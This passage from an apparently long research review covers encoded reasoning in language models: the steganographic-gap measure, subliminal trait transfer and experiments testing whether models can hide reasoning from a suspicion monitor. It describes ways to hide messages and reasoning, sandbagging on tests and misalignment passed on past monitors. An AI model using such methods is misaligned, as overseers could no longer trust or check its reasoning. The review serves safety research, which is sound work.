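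The highest normalised gap in this experiment was 1.00, for GPT-5 after 6,000 examples. By then, the Receiver's own gain (I_rec) had fallen from 87 points to 24, and the gap in percentage points had fallen from 56 to 24. A normalised gap can therefore rise while the amount of private information falls, so it should always be reported with I_rec.

An unfamiliar format can also inflate the gap, which matters more for natural habits. In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues planted six codes, one at a time, and trained a Sentinel only on ordinary summaries. One code, similar to the invented list rule, used numbered lists for English applicants and dashes for Welsh ones. The Receiver decided every case correctly and the Sentinel decided 66% correctly, near the 70% achievable from the finances alone, so the measured gap of 34 points was close to the correct 30.

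Another code used headings in either capitals or lower case. The Sentinel's accuracy on this code was only 48%, and the gap was 52 points. The summaries happened to be longer and more hedged than those it had trained on, so it accepted nearly everyone. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. So about 17 of the 52 points came from the unfamiliar style, and the other 35 or so came from the code.

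### When the measure applies

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the measure. The tester must be able to capture the text and replay it to both models. The tester must also be able to score their responses without letting them do anything irreversible in the real world. Finally, any hidden content must affect performance during the test, because a model that acts on it only weeks later would show no gap.

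Reasoning traces usually meet these conditions, at least for someone with access to the model. Most outsiders don't have that access to closed models, so open-weight models are easier to test.

Even then, the result depends on both models performing as well as they can. A Sentinel that underperforms makes the gap too large, and a Receiver that underperforms makes it too small. The Receiver might underperform on purpose if it recognised the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do well, because the Receiver would have to match the performance of a Sentinel whose ability it may not know.

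### How to test natural habits

All the codes discussed so far were planted. What follows is inference about how the same measure could be applied to habits that nobody planted, such as a model's tendency to use certain phrases or list styles.

Take two models, A and B, of similar ability. Each writes traces for the same questions, and each then answers from its own traces and from the other's. Write a(A) for A's accuracy without a trace and a(A, B) for its accuracy when it reads B's traces. With B as the Sentinel, the gap on A's traces is

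[a(A, A) − a(A)] − [a(B, A) − a(B)].

With A as the Sentinel, the gap on B's traces is

[a(B, B) − a(B)] − [a(A, B) − a(A)].

In the average of the two, a(A) and a(B) cancel, which leaves

own-trace advantage = ½[a(A, A) + a(B, B)] − ½[a(A, B) + a(B, A)].

This is the within-family formula from the handover experiments, with each model treated as its own family, so constant differences in ability cancel, including the different starting points that gave the smaller Qwen model its negative gap. If only one model has a code, the average will be half of that model's gap, so it makes sense to report both gaps as well.

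The models still have to be well matched. If A writes compact traces and B is too weak to fill in the missing steps, B will do badly on A's traces and the advantage will be positive even if the traces contain no code. The two models should have similar accuracy without a trace, and they should also do equally well on traces from a third model that should not favor either one. As before, it is best to use unfinished traces and questions that both models usually fail without a trace.

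One way to control for format in the loan experiment is to have the other model rewrite the text in its own style before answering, while the author reads the original. The gap between the models should close if the only problem was an unfamiliar style, and remain if the text holds something that the other model can't read. Training each model on some of the other's traces for different questions would be a stronger control, but it could also teach the code. A gap that remained after this training would be fairly convincing evidence of encoded information, but one that disappeared could have been caused by either an unfamiliar style or a code that the models had learned.

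The last step is to link the gap to a particular habit. For lists, this means changing bullets to numbers in A's traces, keeping the words the same, and checking whether A's answers change. If they don't, A isn't using its list style on this task, however distinctive that style is.

The study of medical calculations by Pal and colleagues contains enough numbers to try the formula on a small scale, with stated answers removed. For GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B, the own-trace advantage is ½(43 + 38) − ½(39 + 40), or one percentage point. The other two pairs among the three strongest models give 0.5 and 1 points. With only 100 questions, these results neither support nor exclude a small private component. If the four accuracies are treated as independent and close to 50%, distinguishing a two-point advantage from zero would take about 2,500 questions. GPT-OSS-20B's normalised gap can't be calculated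 because its own traces didn't help it.

Of the larger studies, *CoT-X* comes closest to this crossed design, but it shortened the traces first. Cheng and colleagues used unmodified traces but never had their models swap roles, so half the terms in the formula are missing.

### Has anyone found a gap in a deployed model?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the steganographic gap for unmodified reasoning from a deployed model. Anwar and colleagues reproduce one of o3's strange passages and say that it could be harmless or an attempt at encoding, but they don't measure it. They also say that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning, and those tests relied on paraphrasing. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, but this is weaker evidence than a measured gap of zero.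 A model could get a little help from information in its phrasing that only it can use, without being able to carry out a hidden calculation, and people reading its traces would have no reason to notice.

Luo and colleagues come nearest to measuring information that only the author can use, because their results involve a frontier model's text and readers of different strengths. However, they didn't calculate a gap, and they can't confirm that the text is Astra's real reasoning. They predict that writing out the skipped steps would make the text much more useful to weak readers and change little for strong ones. If they are right, weak readers have trouble with the text because they can't fill in those steps themselves, rather than because they lack a key to decode it.

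## Can text carry signals that only closely related models pick up?

Text can carry such signals, at least when a model trains on thousands of examples of it. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait, such as a preference for owls, by training on lists of numbers that a teacher model with the trait wrote. The effect is usually much stronger if both started as the same model. So text can hold information that people can't see and that unrelated models mostly can't use. But encoded reasoning would require a model to read such information from a single trace without first training on such text, and there is little evidence that models can do this.

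### Owls and numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a model in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that it loved owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest, without the owl prompt. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the second copy then picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

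Later experiments use the same method. For example, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask the teacher to continue a list such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, train the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and then ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

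Cloud and colleagues found that computer code and chains of thought about mathematics could also carry traits. Teacher models fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Transfer failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Ordinary style can be copied across base models. Llama and Gemma models both picked up ChatGPT's habits from its dialogues, and a student with any base model can learn to write "certainly" more often. But a slight excess of some numbers seems to make a student prefer owls only if its weights happen to connect numbers and owls in a particular way.

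### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher (as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d, so its weights become θ₀ + d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce this difference, its weights change by

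s = η Jᵀ(Jd).

To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's change, take the dot product:

s · d = η |Jd|².

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for this input. The argument doesn't depend on what the input or the trait is, so the input could be a list of numbers and the trait a love of owls. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different, so the product would no longer be a square and could be positive or negative.

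The theorem covers only a single step and doesn't establish how large the effect is. It doesn't guarantee transfer between different models or rule it out. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) makes a related argument for prompted teachers. Suppose someone keeps the original model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that makes the teacher's numbers most probable. The average loss for any prompt is a constant plus the KL divergence between its outputs and the teacher's. That divergence is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. So with enough data, the numbers identify the prompt, at least for someone who has the same model.

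### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a *steering vector*, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They computed the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. Removing this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers almost completely stopped the trait from transferring. When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait.

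Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector, and reversing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. The theory also helps predict which traits transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, steering never made the original model name the animal, and none of the four transferred.

A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also changes unrelated output, such as which numbers the model picks. Different models represent cats differently, so these side effects should differ too. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered a Qwen model and an OLMo model, each with its own vector for a trait, and measured how well each predicted text that it or the other model had written with that trait. Steering most reliably improved a model's predictions of its own text, and it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

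Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that students of steered teachers learn a steering vector, but they did not find one in students of prompted teachers. The two studies looked for different vectors, which may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the trait prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats". But this difference doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

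Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the link between a teacher model's trait and the numbers it writes is close to random. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer of the trait became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the link came from meaning, for example if a teacher that loved cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, the noise should have blurred the association and weakened the transfer. The result suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal.

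If the mapping from prompts to datasets were completely random, prompts about lions and tigers would produce unrelated datasets. Zhao and Zhong (2026) find in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that related traits cluster, and that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite. This is compatible with a random mapping if the student first recovers "tiger" from the numbers and then generalises to lions. However, measures of the models' output distributions partly predict the clusters, so related prompts may produce somewhat similar data.

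### Does it depend on the training method?

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

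The effect also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the rank-32 student chose wolves 50.4% of the time, but only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left the prompt out of the test.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, show that traits can transfer without LoRA. They gave the teacher its trait with a trained steering vector instead of a prompt, which made the signal stronger, and the trait transferred even when they trained all the student's weights. They also cite a replication in which traits transferred at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and the amount of data suited that rank.

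Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the target animal almost 100% of the time. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point isn't necessary either. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their initial random weights or in the order of their training data. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students on numbers from teachers biased toward a target animal, and trained control students on unbiased numbers. They then counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

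| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
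| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair did better than chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat all the controls, while chance alone would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. But the gains were far smaller than when teacher and student were the same model. The last column leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls.

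Differences in sensitivity could explain why these results differ from the earlier failures. Tang and colleagues read the probability of the animal's name directly from the model and ran thousands of students, so they could detect very small effects. Most earlier studies sampled answers from a few chat models. Gisler and colleagues used 10,000 answers per model, and a 3.6-point rise in the preference for owls was still not statistically significant. A study like that could easily miss the gain of one to three points that is typical between different models.

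Tang and colleagues also used models of 160 million to about a billion parameters with no chat training. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability, although OLMo's was barely affected. The size of these effects may not carry over to larger models or to normal training.

Identical weights aren't enough for strong transfer. Tang and colleagues tested versions of a Pythia model saved partway through its original training. With early versions, transfer was weak even when the teacher and student came from the same version, but it rose sharply with later ones. Some versions were good teachers but poor students, so a failed transfer between two models might be due to either one.

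In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A trait transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This matters for developers who train models this way, but it is weak evidence of what text can carry, because the student receives much more than text, including the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names.

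Other studies have transferred traits between model families using normal-looking prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports this for positive sentiment towards New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan, among others. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text still contained associations with the target. A model from any family could learn from them, so they aren't a signal that only related models pick up.

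### Shuffling and paraphrasing

The number signal is easily disrupted in most chat models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1 nano's numbers across its replies, transfer fell sharply. Schrodi and others found the same for Qwen and Gemma. So the signal in these models seems to depend mostly on which numbers appear together and in what order, not on how common each number is.

Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher began a reply with it. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Any program could count these frequencies, though working out that they point to elephants is much harder without a model that makes the same association.

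Hadley and Gultepe write that paraphrasing destroys the signal too, citing Schrodi and others. Gisler and colleagues give a narrower account of that result, in which Schrodi and others paraphrased the task prompts, so that the student saw different instructions from the teacher, and transfer weakened. A list of numbers has no wording to paraphrase, so this doesn't tell us what would happen if someone reworded a teacher's prose.

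A paraphraser can also add a signal of its own while keeping the meaning intact. Gisler and colleagues had biased teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student trained on paraphrases from a teacher biased toward dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one whose teacher had no system prompt. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points. The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the original sentences insulted dolphins instead.

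A neutral paraphraser wouldn't add a hidden signal of its own, but it might not remove every signal already in the text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes hidden influences in training data that survived when another model paraphrased every sample. They worked regardless of which model wrote the data or trained on it. This fits a pattern in which signals in the content survive rewording and affect many kinds of model, while signals in the exact choice of tokens are easily lost and mostly affect closely related models. The fingerprints that can identify which model wrote a text also partly survive paraphrasing, so identifying the model doesn't mean that a subliminal signal is still there.

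### Training on text is different from reading it

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights a little after each batch of examples, so a pattern too weak to notice in one text can add up over thousands. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model that processes both text and images. After training on 10,000 number sequences from biased teachers, students' internal representations of unrelated images had moved 0.81% of the way towards images of the teacher's favourite animal or colour, compared with 5.44% after 100,000 sequences.

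A model that uses encoded reasoning gets no such training. Its weights stay the same while it writes a trace, so it has to recover the hidden step by reading the text once, in the same context.

Models do badly at identifying the trait behind subliminal data when they read the data instead of training on it. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and also put examples in a model's context, but neither method identified the trait. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and let it propose system prompts over many rounds, with a score for each attempt. None of the 20 final prompts named the right animal.

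The paper's own method succeeded in 18 of 20 runs. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of vectors to replace the system prompt and make the data more probable. It then asks the same model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. The method even found the trait in data from which students had failed to learn it. So a model with fixed weights can help extract the information in the data, but only with a long search over many examples.

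A weak version of the effect may occur without any search. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told Llama models that they loved a certain number and measured how likely they were to name each animal as their favourite. Velmurugan then checked whether the numbers that favoured an animal also became more likely when the prompt expressed love for that animal. The average correlation was 0.11 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 70-billion one, so the effect in one direction predicts only about 1% of the variation in the other. Two Qwen models showed no positive correlation. The prompts also drew attention to a single number, unlike an ordinary list, and Velmurugan cautions that the results don't identify how traits transfer in training.

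A love of owls also stays the same across all 10,000 texts, whereas the intermediate results in encoded reasoning change with each problem. So a pattern that becomes useful only after thousands of examples can't carry those results.

Subliminal learning from reasoning traces is mainly a concern when developers train models on them. A misaligned model could write correct solutions to mathematics problems and pass on its misalignment to a new model that has the same base and is trained on those solutions, even if a monitor read every trace and found nothing wrong.

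One could use the steganographic gap to test whether related models can also read such signals. An unbiased copy of the teacher's model and an unrelated model of similar ability would each see the biased teacher's number lists in context and guess the teacher's favourite animal. The failed attempts at reading suggest that neither would do much better than chance with a few lists. If the copy began to outperform the unrelated model as the number of lists grew, that would show that a model can read a relative's signal without training on it, but not that it can use such a signal to reason.

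## How hard is it for a model to reason in a hidden code?

Most models fail to reason in a hidden code, even when researchers give them the code. The same models readily learn to hide a message they already have, or to reason in an undisguised code. GPT-5.5 did reason in a hidden code from a prompt alone, but only when the visible task left it many arbitrary choices. An ordinary stylistic habit is therefore unlikely to be a working code, although these failures don't show that the most capable models couldn't learn one.

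### Three abilities compared

Schulz and colleagues tested steganographic reasoning alongside the two abilities it combines, steganographic messaging and openly encoded reasoning. In the steganographic reasoning test, each model answered an ordinary request while working through a hidden calculation, storing every intermediate result in surface details of its answer. The simplest calculation required the model to track whether a running total was even or odd. Another required the remainder after dividing by three, and the hardest was a shell game with a ball under one of five cups. In the messaging test, the prompt supplied the values to hide, and in the openly encoded reasoning test, there was no ordinary request to answer.

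The researchers turned off the models' chains of thought and looked for the behaviour in the answers. Models have limited control over their chains of thought, so a failure there might have reflected only that limited control. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it looked.

With prompting alone, several of the eight frontier models could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, got 87% of the values right with an average suspicion score of 1.2. But almost no model could reason steganographically. Giving GPT-5.5 up to five worked examples improved its openly encoded reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning.

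*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reports a similar result for five Claude and GPT models. It used problems that each model nearly always solved when reasoning openly but usually got wrong when answering immediately. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations of model and problem type, and zero in most. Where models did solve the hidden problems, the monitor usually caught them. Hiding known numbers was far easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single-digit numbers without an error, and the monitor noticed only about 1% of its single-digit messages.

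Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned openly encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging in about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it got only 69% of the hidden values right, where guessing would get 50%. In case the code was a bad fit for the model, Schulz and colleagues also let the model invent its own. With its own code, it reached 98% for openly encoded reasoning and 99% for messaging, but stayed between 54% and 59% for steganographic reasoning.

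Supervised fine-tuning is the most favourable test because the model imitates correct examples instead of discovering the behaviour by trial and error. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right. All the models learned openly encoded reasoning within 200 steps.

| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
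|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 (20×) | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7×) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6×) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 (2.4×) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7×) | 300 | 900 (3.0×) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | – | – |

Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the 11 cases, taking 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. Two of the five failures (Qwen on the cups and Inkling on the sum) are less informative, because the researchers stopped after only twice the training that messaging had needed. There is no obvious pattern in which models succeeded. GPT-OSS-120B learned to do it for the cups but not for the sum, even though the sum was the easier calculation.

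Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from fitting the hidden steps and the visible answer into a single pass through the model's layers. Their experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, but it is consistent with how easily models manage each part.

### Does the model use the code it writes?

A model that writes down the right intermediate results may be using them only to send a message, not to reason. Researchers have several ways to check whether its later steps depend on them.

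They can compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when it writes no reasoning. On the cups, steganographic reasoning didn't lift any prompted model above this baseline. Even a gain over the baseline wouldn't prove much by itself, because meaningless text can also raise accuracy. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, put the numbers 1 to 100 before each of Claude Opus 4.5's answers, and its accuracy on multi-step arithmetic rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. The numbers were the same for every question, so they couldn't have stored information about any particular question. Karpov included the full stops for this reason. In 211 cases, a model solved a problem with the full stops but not with the hidden code. The reverse happened in 25 cases.

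Swapping reasoning traces between problems tests whether their content matters. When Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with others of similar length from different problems, all the models they tested became less likely to give their original answers. The content of the traces therefore affected the answers, but the models could have been using its ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code.

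In the failed attempts at steganographic reasoning, the models got the first few values in the sequence right but did no better than chance on the rest, whereas in messaging they stayed accurate throughout. They could apparently do the first few steps within their layers and write down the results, but couldn't continue from what they had written.

The most direct way to check whether a model relies on its written text is to change one stored value and let the model continue. Suppose the running totals should be odd, odd, even, odd, and someone changes the second to "even". If the model relies on its text, every later total will flip. If it recalculates from the question, the later totals will be right.

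Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, ran a simple version of this check on the model that used letters such as "R" and "L" to track coin flips. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 56% or 55%, depending on the letter, when they filled in the first letter for it. Any one letter is right for about half of the problems by chance, so accuracy would be close to 50% if the model relied on that letter completely. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they started the line without supplying a letter, so the model was using the letters to reach its answers.

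Schulz and colleagues changed a value at every position in eight runs that had learned steganographic reasoning. In Qwen's run on the sum, an error in the first position carried over to 2.5% of later values. An error in the fourth position carried over to 45%, and later errors carried over to between 80% and 95%. Qwen seems to have recalculated the total when only a few numbers came before the error, and otherwise relied on its text. This switch came at about the point where the failed runs fell to chance, which suggests that these models can do roughly three or four steps within their layers.

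Other models were less consistent. Nemotron, trained on the same sum, followed the error in 28% of later values and returned to the correct total in 43%. The change also gives a model text it wouldn't have written, so the check shows only what the model does when its text and its own calculation disagree.

A transformer can add up a list in parallel within its layers, so a correct sum is weak evidence that it used its text. The cups task is a stricter test because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves without writing down where the ball is. The theory doesn't give the limit for a particular model, and it could be more than the ten moves in the prompting experiments.

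### A small gain that didn't come from a code

These controls change how we should interpret an earlier positive result. In 2025, Zolkowski and others reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when asked to encode its reasoning subtly (75.6% against 72.1%), and took this as a sign of encoded reasoning. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability. Two improved, Qwen3-235B by 12.1 percentage points and GPT-5-nano by 8.5.

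However, the encoding instructions also explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding that explanation to the baseline, with no mention of encoding, raised the scores of six of the seven models by 3.6 to 8.3 points. The explanation accounted for roughly half of the gain in the two models that had improved under the encoding instructions.

The other half held up in a larger test, at 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano. For Qwen3-235B it grew as the sequences got longer, as one might expect if the model were storing its progress in the text. But when the researchers decoded the text, they recovered the hidden values no better than chance. Qwen3-235B wrote about 4.5 sentences of the kind that could carry the code whether it had three values to store or twelve, so the number of these sentences reflected its writing style.

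Having Qwen3-235B write a normal answer first didn't help, so extra room to compute doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy. Schulz and colleagues think that trying to encode each step probably makes the model work through the task one step at a time, but they haven't tested this. The pattern was recognisable, the model was told to use it as a code, and accuracy did improve, but the pattern wasn't carrying the information. A natural habit that goes along with better answers is much weaker evidence of encoded reasoning than this combination was.

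### When the visible task makes it easy

Steganographic reasoning did work when the visible task was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries several combinations of items and reports the best. It doesn't matter much which combinations it tries, so those choices can store information without making the visible answer worse. With only a prompt, GPT-5.5 tracked an even-or-odd total over 24 steps with 92% accuracy, compared with 46% when it answered without reasoning. The values it stored were correct at every position. The other eight models lost track, most within the first few steps.

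Reinforcement learning also worked here. When rewarded for each value, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from chance to storing every value correctly in about 20 steps. Real training is more likely to reward only the final answer. With that reward, the same model stayed at chance for all 40 steps, but a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% by step 30. It also learned to store the intermediate totals correctly without being rewarded for it. The prompt still told it which code to use, and its answers looked fairly suspicious, with an average score of 5.2.

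In the two reinforcement learning runs that succeeded, 84% and 71% of later values reflected an error the researchers had introduced, so the models were mostly reading what they had stored. Schulz and colleagues' explanation is that the choices carrying the code required no other work from the model, which made the task almost the same as openly encoded reasoning.

### Why these failures are weaker evidence than they seem

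Schulz and colleagues trained smaller models but tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of their three methods. More capable models did better on the packing puzzle. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the prompted models, and only the larger Qwen model learned the task when training rewarded just the final answer.

Some failures may also reflect a refusal to try. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of their main prompting experiments because the models often refused the requests, and Karpov had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 for the same reason.

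A model can also learn the skill suddenly. While Qwen was training on the sum, it produced no fully correct sequences until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% of its sequences were fully correct until about step 9,500. The share then passed 90% within about 900 steps. Anyone who had stopped training at step 9,000 would probably have concluded that the model couldn't learn the skill.

In reinforcement learning, the main obstacle may be finding a code rather than using one. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025), a forum post on the coin-flip experiments, reports that only one of three final runs found a working substitution. When the prompt suggested one, the model learned it quickly and consistently. Frontier training involves far more attempts, so a model is more likely to find a code by chance. A model may also extend a code once it has one. In another of Skaf and colleagues'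 experiments, a model penalized for naming certain characters in stories began to use stand-ins for those names and for other characters' names too.

*StegoBench* (2026) fine-tuned models on 18 ways of hiding messages and found that success depended more on the method than on the model's size. A model that fails with a handful of codes might therefore still succeed with an easier one, though this is less likely if models were also allowed to design their own codes.

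Newer models may be better at reasoning in a hidden code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### How likely is it that an ordinary habit is a code?

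Most of these caveats concern what a model could learn if someone trained it to hide its reasoning. But a natural habit would have to become a code without anyone supplying the code, showing examples or rewarding each correct step. The models in these experiments had at least some of that help and only very simple calculations to do, and they still mostly failed.

Bayes' rule shows how much a habit tells us:

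odds of a code after seeing the habit = odds before × P(habit | code) / P(habit | no code).

Nearly every model has recognisable habits, so they are almost certain to appear with or without a hidden code. Noticing one therefore hardly changes the odds that a model is using a code, which the failures suggest are low to begin with. The odds would rise a lot if changing one instance of the habit altered the model's later steps in a predictable way, because that would be very unlikely without a code.

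Unlike the codes in these experiments, a habit in a mathematics trace appears in text about the problem the model is solving, so the model doesn't have to write about something unrelated at the same time. But a model with no reason to hide a step can state it openly.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model would work on one question while appearing to reason about another. They trained Qwen3-235B with rewards it could have earned by doing so, but it always found an easier way to earn them. What it wrote about one question made no difference to its accuracy on the other.

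A private signal did emerge in a separate experiment, which rewarded the model for answering correctly while its reasoning misled the untrained version of itself. The model learned to treat ordinary backtracking words such as "wait" as a cue to return to its earlier answer, while the untrained version followed the false reasoning that came after them. So a common verbal habit can acquire a private use, but here it took a very unusual reward, and the right answer was still stated plainly in the text.

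A model's reasoning moves can also carry a message. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, showed this in four model families without making the reasoning less useful. But they imposed the scheme themselves, and carrying a message is easy for models compared with reasoning in a hidden code.

If a natural code did develop, the packing puzzle suggests it would most likely be in choices that don't affect the visible task. Software agents make many such choices, for example when naming variables, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them.

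## What does a paraphrase test show, and what can paraphrasing remove?

A paraphrase test can show that a model's reasoning works about as well when reworded. Anthropic has found this for three Claude models in mathematics, so they probably don't depend much on a code in their exact wording when solving mathematics problems. But unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out a code, because the paraphraser may have left it intact, and a drop in accuracy doesn't prove there is one, because a clumsy paraphrase can also cause errors. As a defence, paraphrasing can destroy codes in wording and layout, but it can introduce errors and can't restore what a model leaves out.

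### A test and a defence

The invented model uses bulleted lists for even running totals and numbered lists for odd ones. If a paraphraser gives every list bullets, the model will treat every total as even, so its answers should get worse. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing traces and checking whether accuracy falls. Developers could also use paraphrasing as a defence, by having a second model reword the reasoning while the first is still working. The first model would continue from the reworded text, and its list styles could no longer carry the total forward.

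When paraphrasing is used to test for encoded reasoning, the paraphraser needs to remove any code and keep all the ordinary reasoning. Otherwise, nobody can tell why accuracy changed or stayed the same. When paraphrasing is used as a defence against encoded reasoning, it can be worth using even if it lowers accuracy somewhat, but it has to work on every trace the model writes.

In 2023, Lanham and others altered chains of thought in several ways, including paraphrasing them, cutting them short and replacing them with filler. According to Liu and colleagues, these alterations sometimes changed the model's final answer and sometimes didn't. The same year, Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing as a defence, in which an independent model rewrites each text before passing it on.

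### A new format can look like a lost code

The most direct test is to stop a model after each paragraph, reword the paragraph, and let the model continue from the new version. Fabien Roger explored this at Anthropic in 2025 and found that the procedure seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, without rewording any of them, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7 percentage points. That drop can't have come from paraphrasing that destroyed encoded reasoning.

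If Roger had also paraphrased the blocks and reported only the total drop in performance, readers could easily have mistaken it for evidence of encoded reasoning, even though a model that has learned to reason in one format may simply do worse in any other.

One control would be to first train the model on its own traces, divided into blocks but not reworded, and then start paraphrasing. The model would already be used to the blocks, so they couldn't explain a further fall. Roger sees another problem that this control wouldn't solve. After reading a paraphrased paragraph, the model will probably write the next one partly in the paraphraser's style, and the paraphraser will then reword that paragraph too. After twenty paragraphs, the text could be much worse for reasons unrelated to any code.

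### Training on paraphrases instead

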